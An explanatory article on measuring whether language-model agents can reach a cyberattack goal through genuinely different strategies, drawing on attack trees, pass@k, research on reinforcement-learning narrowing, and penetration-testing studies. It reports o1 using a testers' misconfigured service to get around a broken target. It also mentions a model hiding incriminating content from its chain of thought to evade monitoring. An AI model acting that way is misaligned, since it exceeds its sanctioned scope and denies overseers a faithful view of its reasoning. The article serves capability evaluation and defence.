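# Do reasoning models pursue one attack goal through several strategies, and what does that say about their cyber capability?

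## What counts as a different strategy for the same attack goal?

AI developers and government institutes now measure how well language models can attack computer systems. They give a model an objective, such as reading a protected file on a test network, and let it choose how to get there. The published results usually record whether the model reached the objective, but much less often how. A defender who closes one route wants to know whether the attacker has another. Fixing a weak password is enough if every successful attempt relied on it, but not if the attempts exploited several unrelated weaknesses.

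### Models, agents and tests

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers or acts. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding good outputs; for mathematics and code, a program can check whether the output is right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, these models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", and do better on hard problems when they can use more computation.

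An agent is a model that repeatedly issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. A model on its own only produces text, so it needs a harness, which is software that turns the text into actions on a computer, feeds the results back, and supplies tools, memory, prompts and limits. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat. (It calls the added tools and memory a "scaffold"; harness in the broad sense includes both.) This cycle lets an agent try an approach, see it fail and try something else.

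A run is an agent's complete attempt at a task, from a fresh start. The simplest tasks are capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises where the attacker proves success by finding a hidden string. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025) used ten such practice machines. Each was a virtual computer with realistic flaws and two hidden strings, one accessible from an ordinary user's account and the other only from the administrator's.

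A cyber range is a larger environment, a simulated network for attack and defence exercises. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built one called "The Last Ones" that simulates a corporate network. An attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

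How far an agent gets also depends on its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in a run. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the institute's comparison of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks showed that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a human one minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. An agent that stops after one failed approach may have run out of tokens.

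### Four levels of difference

Two runs against the same target almost never match word for word, so knowing that they differed is of little use unless we also know at what level.

At the shallowest level, two attempts differ only in their commands. For example, two agents map a network with different scanning tools, or with the same tool on different settings, and get the same information.

A technique is a single kind of attacking action, such as reusing a stolen password. Security specialists often label techniques using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do; Nakano and colleagues limited their agent to 30 of its entries. These labels are useful for counting, but they don't match the distinction a defender cares about, which is whether attacks rely on the same weakness. Guessing a password and reusing a stolen one are different techniques, yet a login that requires a second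 proof of identity can stop both. Conversely, an agent that reuses stolen passwords on two unrelated systems has used one technique but found two separate weaknesses.

Runs can also differ in the order of their steps. An agent may look for readable files before or after it tries the login page. If it relies on the same weaknesses in both orders, a defender can stop it with the same repair.

Strategy is the deepest level. It is the plan behind a route, which is a chain of techniques that leads from the starting position to the objective. Two strategies are distinct if they depend on different weaknesses, so that fixing one weakness leaves the other exploitable. A defender can check this by examining the target and its defences, without judging how different the two attacks look.

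### Attack trees

Security analysts have had a notation for this since the 1990s. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) draws the attacker's goal as the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it as branches. The attacker needs only one of the branches under an OR node, but all of the branches under an AND node. In Schneier's example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or having arranged a faulty installation beforehand, so these are OR branches. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node, because the thief must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

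A defender can use the notation to work out what a repair would achieve. In one version of the tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Schneier supposes that the defender pays this person more, so that a bribe would now cost $80,000. The cost of the cheapest attack then rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can switch to another branch, which Schneier says is presumably hiring thugs to make threats. But bribes and threats both depend on someone who knows the combination and can give it away, so a defender who removed that weakness would prevent both attacks.

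Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees* gives the notation a formal meaning. It defines an attack as an unordered collection of components, and a tree as shorthand for a set of alternative attacks. One example tree, for getting a free lunch, unfolds into six attacks. In one, the diner orders a meal and leaves through the bathroom window; in another, the diner orders a meal and just runs. These count as two attacks because one component differs, but both rely on the restaurant serving before it takes payment, so charging first would defeat both. The formalism has the right structure for counting strategies, but its units are the attacker's actions, which must first be translated into the weaknesses they rely on.

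Suppose an attacker wants to read a protected file on a small network. Route A exploits a software flaw in the public website, then uses a service account that has more permissions than it needs. Route B starts with a stolen employee password, then uses the same service account. Route C reads a backup copy of the file left open by a misconfiguration.

| Route | Weaknesses it needs | Open after the defender restricts the account? | Open after the defender fixes the website? |
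|---|---|---|---|
| A | website flaw AND excessive permissions | no | no |
| B | stolen password AND excessive permissions | no | yes |
| C | open backup | yes | yes |

Strategies A and B both need the service account, so restricting it stops both but leaves C working. Fixing only the website stops A but not B, which can make them look like separate strategies even though both depend on the service account. A cautious rule is to count two strategies as distinct only if they don't both depend on the same weakness. By that rule, an agent that has used A and B has shown one strategy, while an agent that has used A and C has shown two.

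Counting the branches of a drawing will not do as a substitute. The example can be written as

(website AND account) OR (password AND account) OR backup,

with three branches at the top, or as

(account AND (website OR password)) OR backup,

with two. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that rewritings of this kind leave the set of attacks unchanged. The shape of the tree reflects the habits of the person who drew it.

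The cautious rule can undercount strategies. Suppose three routes need weaknesses x and y, y and z, and x and z. Every pair overlaps, so the rule counts them as one strategy, yet no single repair stops all three. A defender therefore needs at least as many repairs as there are distinct strategies, and sometimes more. Deciding what counts as one weakness also takes some judgement. A defender who resets accounts one at a time would count ten weak passwords as ten weaknesses, while one who changes the login system for everybody would count them as one.

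AND branches make long attacks more fragile than they look. The AI Security Institute describes a model that found a five-step chain by which an ordinary user of a computing system could reach other users' work and data. The five steps make up one strategy, and fixing any of them breaks it unless the attacker has a substitute for that step. It is hard to tell from an attack tree whether a substitute exists, because the tree contains only the attacks its makers thought of. Schneier acknowledges this and suggests having someone else work on the draft, over months if necessary.

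### Switching, variety and listing

The word "flexibility" covers three behaviours that can occur separately.

An agent switches strategy within a run when one approach fails and it moves to a plan that relies on a different weakness. Repeating the failed approach with altered commands does not count as switching, however many commands the agent tries. Nakano and colleagues describe agents that repeated earlier tactics in this way when left to their own reasoning, though the models they tested (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3) are several generations old.

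A tester can see variety only by comparing runs. On the example network, one run might go through the website and the next through the open backup. An agent that can't switch strategies could still produce this variety by picking a route roughly at random at the start and sticking to it until the tokens run out. Conversely, an agent that always starts with the website, but would turn to the backup if the website attack failed, will look rigid on a network where that attack always works.

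Listing means naming alternatives without pursuing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a harmless example, in which a reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before giving a single answer to a riddle, "coffee bean". Listing is easier to mistake for pursuit in attack plans, because a paragraph that weighs a stolen password against a software flaw makes the model seem able to use either.

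Strategic flexibility is the ability to reach the objective by another strategy when the first is blocked. An agent shows this directly when it switches strategies and then succeeds. If different runs succeed with different strategies, the agent can carry out more than one, but it still might not switch when the first is blocked. An agent that only lists several strategies hasn't shown that it can carry them out or switch between them.

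### What a written plan is worth as evidence

Reading an agent's chain of thought is the obvious way to find out what it was attempting. The reader then has to determine separately whether the agent pursued the plan it mentioned and whether that plan could have worked.

The evidence on whether models pursue the strategies they state depends on how far ahead the plan reaches. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play Texas Hold'em poker and compared each stated decision with the move that followed. When models put their decision on a marked line, the two disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The rate was 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, counting only the 62% of its responses that contained the line. When Wang instead used a simple program to pick the decision out of free-running text, apparent disagreement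 for Haiku and Gemini rose to 22–26%, largely because the text mentioned several possible moves and the program often picked the wrong one. Counting the attack strategies named in a chain of thought could similarly mistake options mentioned in passing for strategies the model chose.

An attack plan may cover dozens of moves, whereas a poker decision covers only one. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on web, coding and simulated household tasks. Each model wrote a plan, which stayed in view while it worked but was not enforced. The models carried out the declared steps in the declared order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They followed longer plans less often. For Qwen3.6 on the household tasks, the share dropped from 36.5% for plans of four or five steps to about 1% for plans of eight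 to ten.

That test is strict. A run fails if it takes two steps in the wrong order, which wouldn't change the attack strategy, so the figures probably overstate how often agents abandon a strategy altogether. They are still a good reason not to treat a ten-step plan in a transcript as a record of ten steps taken.

An alternative plan doesn't count as another strategy if it relies on a weakness the target does not have, however sensible it sounds. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) checks every plan and every executed action against a formal model of the task, and finds little evidence that prompting methods or agent designs make language models competent planners. Agents may also fail to use an alternative that would work. In the text-based grid worlds of *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), some failures seemed to come from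 how agents turned available information into action, not from a lack of relevant information.

Research is mixed on whether written reasoning is faithful, meaning whether it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several experiments in which models used a hint in the prompt to reach their answer but did not mention it, and other work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could often read the final answer from the internal activity of two large reasoning models well before the text revealed it, especially on easy recall questions. Yet backtracking in the text occurred almost only in responses where the internal signals also showed a large shift. None of these experiments involved an attack on a computer system, so this finding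 may not carry over to hacking. If it does, a passage in which an agent gives up on one approach is better evidence of the agent's actual reasoning than a passage in which it surveys its options.

The absence of a strategy from a model's chain of thought is also weak evidence that the model didn't consider it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

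The agent's actions are the better record. In engineering guidance from January 2026, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an attempt, which holds everything the agent wrote and every tool it used, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment afterwards. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A tester studying attack strategies needs both. The outcome shows whether the agent reached the objective, and the commands in the transcript and the target's responses show which weaknesses it used.

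### Success rate and pass@k

Most published figures don't show how a model reached its objective. According to the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the institute usually reports average pass rates, which can hide important detail when reported alone. The pass rate is the share of individual runs that reach the objective, so 3 successes in 10 runs make 30%.

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, and for that case researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The standard estimate comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. If a tester has made n runs and c of them succeeded, then for any k up to n

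pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 10 runs, there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five failures and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five runs. The fraction is 21/252, or about 8%, and pass@5 is about 92%.

A more obvious calculation raises the 70% failure rate to the fifth power and subtracts the result from one, which gives 83%. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is too low on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that their own formula requires the runs to be independent and n to be reasonably large relative to k. With only ten runs, seven of them failures, the formula puts pass@8 at exactly 100%, which is implausible.

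Pass@k is designed to score whether attempts succeed, regardless of how. Chen and colleagues used it to grade computer programs, accepting any program that passed their tests. Earlier measures had compared each program with a reference solution, which penalised correct programs that were written differently. Chen and colleagues also found that sampling more randomly raised pass@k when k was large, because it made the attempts more diverse. Diversity can therefore raise pass@k, but a high score does not show whether the attempts differed in strategy or only in their commands.

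Suppose two agents each succeed in 3 of 10 runs on the example network, one by routes A and B, the other by routes A and C. Both have a success rate of 30% and a pass@5 of 92%. If the defender restricts the service account, routes A and B close, so the second agent still has a route it has completed before and the first has none. The first agent might still find the open backup, which can be checked with a route-closure test, where the task is run again after the repair.

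## Does training for reasoning widen or narrow the range of approaches a model tries?

An agent that never uses the open backup may not know how, or its training may have taught it to start elsewhere. Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Since 2025, researchers have debated whether this training gives models new approaches or makes them repeat a few that already worked. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and code.

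### How the training works

The technical name is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It usually starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training of this kind. One round goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem and makes several separate attempts, often eight.
2. A program checks each final answer and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
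3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average of the group. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an attempt's credit is its score minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that text from attempts with positive credit becomes more likely and text from attempts with negative credit becomes less likely.

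The program checks only the answer, so two approaches that both work earn the same score per attempt. They can still fare very differently. Suppose approaches A and B both solve a problem every time, and the model picks A in 30% of attempts, picks B in 10%, and goes wrong in the other 60%. Ten typical attempts contain three successes by A, one by B and six failures, for an average score of 0.4. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, each success earns 0.6 and each failure −0.4. The totals are

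A: 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, B: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, failure: 6 × (−0.4) = −2.4.

A collects three times as much credit as B only because the model tried it three times as often. To turn credit into probabilities, let the algorithm multiply each probability by e^(credit/2) and then rescale them to add up to 100%. Repeating this gives:

| Round | A | B | Failure | A for every B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% | 3.0 |
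| 1 | 70.0% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 84.9% | 9.5% | 5.6% | 8.9 |
| 3 | 88.4% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 11.0 |

B's share of attempts rises a little at first, as the share of failures falls, and then shrinks even though B never fails. Chance makes this worse in practice. If a model picks B 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that it won't try B at all in a group of eight attempts, and B then gets no reward in that round.

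The training objective neither rewards nor penalizes a model for narrowing to fewer correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that once a model puts all its probability on correct answers, it gets the same, maximal score however that probability is divided among them. If A and B are both correct, an even split between them scores the same as A alone, so the objective does nothing to restore B once it has become unlikely.

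### The case for narrowing

The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and the same problems in mathematics, programming and image understanding. For each model, they measured pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for values of k up to 128 or, on some tests, 1,024.

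With one attempt, the trained models won. As k reached the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. A separate run followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training, with these results on mathematics problems it had not trained on:

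| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 training steps, before most of the loss. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three produced models that matched or slightly outperformed the starting model at k = 256. The narrowing in this experiment is real but modest, and it depends on how long training lasts.

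On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that its starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach and adds no fundamentally new ones. They also checked, on only two problems, that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions.

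Pass@k counts solved problems, so it can miss the loss of a second approach to a problem the model still solves. A defender would care about that loss, and Zhou and Li (2026) measured it directly in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, treating reorderings as the same. Zhou and Li sampled 320 attempts per puzzle and calculated the share of valid solutions a model found.

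In one training run of a 3-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose from 5.1% at step 50 to 28.5% at step 275, while the share of solutions found fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. In a second run with a different algorithm, accuracy rose from 12.1% to 42.9% and the share fell from 46.7% to 26.8%. The share also halved on puzzles that the model solved throughout, so losing the ability to solve harder puzzles can't fully explain the decline.

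Whether training appears to narrow the range depends on the starting point. Before any training, the model in the first run found only 9.7% of solutions, slightly fewer than it found at the end. But Zhou and Li measure from step 50 because fewer than 3% of the untrained model's answers had a valid format. Training first widened the range of usable solutions the model could produce, then narrowed it.

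Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operation, or "entrance". The trained model rarely used some entrances, and completed a solution through them in only 1.8% of attempts. When the researchers wrote the entrance for it and left the rest open, the figure rose to 21.2%. With the same help at step 50, the figure was 11.3%, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them. An attack approach that never appears in repeated runs may therefore still be within a model's ability.

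### Longer training, stricter scoring and rewards for variety

One reply comes from Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), who suggested in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stuck to a single field, such as mathematics, and ended before real exploration could begin. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on more kinds of task, with measures meant to preserve variety.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) examines the results question by question. Four of the ProRL researchers co-wrote it, so it is neither an independent check nor an attack by a rival group. With up to thousands of attempts per question, one ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Both solved another 2,388. Some of these differences must be luck, since a model with a tiny chance of solving a question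 may or may not succeed within the attempts allowed.

Some of the new successes still look solid. On three kinds of puzzle, a ProRL model stayed ahead of its base model up to the largest number of attempts tested. Other gains were in reliability. On hard graph-colouring problems, training raised the share solved in one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. For an attacker with limited time, this reliability may matter more than a solution that appears once in two thousand attempts.

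Wu and colleagues also found small net losses in larger models. The two 14-billion-parameter models lost 23 questions each, and gained 8 and 16. Both already solved most of the questions, which leaves less room for change in either direction.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, about the scoring. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they argue that pass@k overstates base models' ability, because with enough attempts these models often reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained 32-billion-parameter model kept a clear lead over its base model up to k = 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. It showed no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to training only on mathematics problems with whole-number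 answers.

This weakens the claim that base models can already do everything, at least on hard problems with short answers, but it does not rule out the narrowing. Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning, though they ran it several times on each solution and checked some difficult cases by hand. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand, for far fewer problems, and found that their base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 hard school-level problems it answered correctly. Yue and colleagues also saw the same crossover in programming, where a model can hardly pass a full set of tests by guessing. Lucky answers do not explain the loss in Countdown either, because every counted solution is a valid calculation.

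Work from 2026 reopens the question of new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that training creates new successes and then hides them by continuing to drill problems the model has already solved. Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight attempts. If its true success rate is 1/8, then

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256,

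which is 1 for all practical purposes. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it can still push probability towards the favoured solution and squeeze out others.

To test this, they tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in the current group of eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. In ordinary training, going from five passes through the data to twenty raised average pass@1 on two tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that drop in pass@256.

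The proposed remedy reduces or stops updates on problems the model already solves. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, while a standard method lowered it to 68.7%. It also raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1%, slightly below GRPO's 39.6%. These experiments show that the narrowing can be avoided, but they used one training set and models of about one size, so they don't show whether larger developers avoid it.

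*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a related condition, which is that the training helps when a model's most common answer is correct and harms when the model sometimes gives the correct answer but gives another more often. If so, the narrowing should be worst on problems the model solves only occasionally, which are also the problems where repeated attempts help most.

Other methods encourage variety directly. According to *Rebellious Student* (2026), they either keep the model's word-by-word choices more random or reward differences between whole solutions, and both tend to capture surface variation. An attacking agent could therefore be rewarded for using different commands rather than different strategies. Zhou and Li found that prompting their model to try other approaches did not recover the lost solutions. But blending some layers of the trained model with those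 from training step 50 increased the share of solutions found by a relative 37%, with no loss in single-attempt accuracy.

Learning from examples appears to narrow models less than reinforcement learning does. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model, using the same mathematics data. Training the model to imitate worked solutions maintained or increased the number of problems it solved on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced that number on four. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) they plotted. Developers often combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so a reasoning model isn't necessarily narrower than its base model.

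These studies provide good evidence that standard reinforcement learning, continued for long enough, makes a model's separate attempts more alike, but weaker evidence that it adds nothing new. None of them covers the large commercial models that do best in cyber tests, and the largest model they compare has 32 billion parameters.

### Searching within one attempt

All of this concerns differences between attempts. Within one attempt, reasoning models seem to search more. They check intermediate results, go back when a line of thought fails, and split a problem into smaller goals.

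Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied where these habits come from. They gave a small Qwen model and a small Llama model the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen, which already checked its work and backtracked before the training, improved much more. When Llama was first trained on examples of these behaviours, it improved about as much as Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. So reinforcement learning seems to strengthen search habits that a model already has, which fits Yue and colleagues' observation that base models' correct solutions often contain some reflection.

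Trying more approaches doesn't help if the model drops each one before working it out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this "underthinking". On hard mathematics and science questions, the reasoning models they tested switched ideas more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and many wrong answers contained an early idea that could have led to the solution. This correlation is weak evidence that switching causes errors, because hard questions could cause both. But accuracy also rose when the researchers discouraged the model, without retraining it, from producing words that announce a new idea, so at least some of the switching was harmful.

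A model can search more within each attempt while its attempts become more alike. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in some models, where training made the choice of the next token more uncertain on average but made the final answers more concentrated. An attacking agent could likewise change strategy partway through every run but make the same change each time.

### The security evidence

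Little research has tested any of this on attacks. The most direct comparison is a preliminary one by Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, a study of how to train a small model for penetration testing, meaning authorised attacks that look for weaknesses. They ran three models with and without step-by-step reasoning on two sets of tasks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions, and AutoPenBench has 33 tasks that range from simple exercises to known real-world flaws. A task counted as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded. Converted from percentages into tasks, the results were:

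| Model | Cybench, with reasoning | Cybench, without | AutoPenBench, with reasoning | AutoPenBench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

Reasoning did not change the number of tasks solved on Cybench. On AutoPenBench, one model solved one fewer task with reasoning, another solved two fewer and the third solved three more, so the three models together solved 15 tasks with reasoning and 15 without. Differences this small could easily be chance. The agents had only 15 turns per task on Cybench and 30 on AutoPenBench, which leaves little room to recover from a failed approach. All three models are also now far behind the best.

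The comparison also switches reasoning on and off in a finished model, so it gives some evidence on whether thinking before acting helps, but none on whether reinforcement learning widened or narrowed the range of approaches the model tries.

Kong and colleagues also report how many subtasks each model completed, and the gaps are larger on this measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 63.6% of subtasks on Cybench with reasoning and 30.5% without it. On AutoPenBench, it completed 12.6% with reasoning and 28.4% without it. But the subtasks follow a solution the designers had in mind, and the researchers prefer the overall success rate because an agent may find a valid alternative. A strategically flexible agent could therefore score badly on subtasks.

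Their own training had two stages. It started from an 8-billion-parameter model that could already reason, so this work also lacks a comparison with a model that had no reasoning training. In the first stage, the model learned from more than 500 written accounts of how experts had broken into practice machines. At each step, it received the highest reward for producing the expert's exact command and partial credit for a similar one. The scoring gave no credit for a different approach that would have worked equally well.

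In the second stage, the model attacked practice targets and received their responses. It earned 1 point for capturing the hidden string and 0.1 for each valid command that ran successfully, and it lost 0.1 for each malformed or failed command. GRPO then assigned credit to each run as a whole. The penalty probably discourages careless commands, but it also penalizes probing, since an attacker learns from some failed commands that an approach won't work.

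The full training raised the number of tasks the model solved from 1 to 8 on AutoPenBench and from 3 to 6 on Cybench. With either stage alone, it solved only 3 on AutoPenBench. The trained model also used 31% fewer tokens on Cybench, about 1.64 million against 2.39 million, which Kong and colleagues interpret as more direct problem-solving. The model may have become better at judging which approach to try, or it may tend to try fewer. The results don't show which, because the study reports only success within three runs, not the approaches the model tried.

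In *Pen-Strategist*, Ginige, Marasinghe and colleagues (2026) come closer to training a model in strategy itself. They used reinforcement learning on data from 240 practice machines to teach a 14-billion-parameter model to propose the next strategy in a penetration test. Adding the model to existing agent systems increased subtask completion by 47.5%. However, each training example pairs a situation with a single "ground truth" strategy taken from a written solution, so a model can learn to choose a good next move but is not shown alternatives for the same situation.

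### What should carry over to live targets

The pressure towards one favoured approach should also affect attacking agents. The second stage of Pentest-R1 uses the same kind of credit as mathematics training, and an approach that succeeds early and often will receive more of it. Varied targets should discourage an agent from using one approach everywhere, because an agent that always starts with the website will fail wherever the website is secure. But every Countdown puzzle is different too, and the model still settled on fewer solutions to each one. On a network with several open routes, an agent could likewise learn to assess the target well and still take the same route every time.

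The claim that training can't add new approaches is less likely to carry over. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that the limit may come from training in which the model answers once and never gets to revise its work in response to feedback. They think agents that interact with an environment over many turns could have new experiences and learn from them. No study described here tests that for attacks. The argument about lucky guesses matters less as well, since an agent can't realistically guess a long hidden string. (It might still reach the string through a shortcut the designers overlooked, which would be a route of its own.)

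Feedback should also make a narrow opening less harmful. A mathematics model that starts badly may reach a wrong answer without any sign of trouble, whereas an agent that tries a closed login is refused immediately. If Zhou and Li's finding holds for attacks, the agent may be able to complete another strategy once something prompts it to start one.

Underthinking probably also happens when agents work on live systems. When a command is refused, the agent often can't tell whether the weakness is absent or the command was slightly wrong. It may give up too soon on a route that would have worked, or use its whole token budget adjusting a command that can't work.

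## Do models change plan when an attack approach fails?

The *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report for its first reasoning model, describes an early case. During testing, o1 received a capture-the-flag task whose target had failed to start because of a bug. Unable to connect, the model searched the test network for the target and found a management service that the testers had left open by mistake. It used the service to examine the broken target and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it used the same service to start a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the hidden string.

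The bug had closed the planned route before the run began, so the testers accidentally tested how the model responds when a route is closed. The model's new route relied on a misconfiguration in the testers' own equipment rather than the flaw they had planted in the target, so it was a different strategy. OpenAI reports that the model chose these steps itself. But this was a single run of o1, a model from 2024, so it can't show how often o1 would have found such a workaround or whether it could have completed the planned attack.

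Most capture-the-flag tasks are a poor test of whether models change strategy after a failure. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* that designers build these tasks around a single attack path. An agent that fails has often found the right weakness but made a mistake in exploiting it, in which case it should try again with better commands. To see a change of strategy, testers need a target with several weaknesses.

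### Attacks on a simulated company network

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) used a target of this kind, a public training network called Game of Active Directory (GOAD). Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, computers and permissions. GOAD has five Windows servers, about 30 user accounts and many weaknesses that exist side by side. The agent started on a machine inside the network, with a list of likely usernames but no passwords, and had to take over as many accounts as it could.

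The Cochise harness divides the work between a planner and an executor. The planner keeps a written tree of tasks and chooses the next one. The executor turns that task into commands, gets up to ten rounds to complete it, and reports back. The planner then updates the tree and chooses another task. Because the executor retains nothing between tasks, any change of strategy has to come from the planner. The harness makes the planner reconsider after every task, but the model decides whether to continue with the current approach or switch to another.

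The study compared five configurations: two non-reasoning models (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3), two reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3), and one that used o1 as the planner and GPT-4o as the executor. In a replication report with the same title, Happe and Cito (2026) explain that they repeated each configuration until two runs in a row produced no new account and no new lead. The slowest configuration took six runs to reach that point, so they gave every configuration six runs of up to two hours.

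The pair led by o1 compromised an average of 1.83 accounts per run. A third-party summary of Happe and Cito puts Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.83 and the non-reasoning models at 0.33. Over six runs, these averages come to 11, 5 and 2 accounts, counting an account once for each run in which it was compromised. In the project's own description, copied on the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, o1 also ranks first, with Gemini behind it, and DeepSeek-V3 compromised few accounts.

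The most useful comparison is between GPT-4o alone and GPT-4o with o1 as its planner. GPT-4o wrote the commands in both setups, so the second setup's advantage should come from o1's planning. That advantage may not come from reasoning training, since o1 and GPT-4o may differ in other ways, and the number of runs is small. Reasoning wasn't enough for Qwen3, which didn't use the results of its commands to update its plan and often reported successes that hadn't happened.

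The comparison also equalizes time but not cost. An average run cost $23.28 with o1 and $0.26 with DeepSeek-V3, so the price of one o1 run would buy about 90 DeepSeek runs. Those extra runs might well keep finding the same few accounts, but an attacker with a fixed budget would want to know whether they find more.

### What the researchers counted as adapting

Happe and Cito conclude that the models can "dynamically adapt attack strategies". They support this with several kinds of behaviour, only some of which are changes of strategy.

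The most frequent change is repair. About 36% of the commands from the o1 configuration were invalid, and the agent often corrected them after reading the error message. It also installed missing software. One password-cracking program failed in 94% of its uses, and the executor often switched to another. All of this counts as retrying with different commands. Switching password crackers, for example, still relies on the password being easy to crack, so a stronger password would defeat both programs.

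Other changes of plan targeted a different kind of weakness. The agent guessed likely passwords, but it also searched shared folders, read the documents it found there and recovered a working login from one of them. Guessing relies on a weak password, whereas searching works if somebody has left any password, however strong, in a file that others can read. A stricter password policy would therefore stop the guessing but not the searching. Here the planner itself directed attacks on unrelated weaknesses, without a fixed rule that made it look in the folders.

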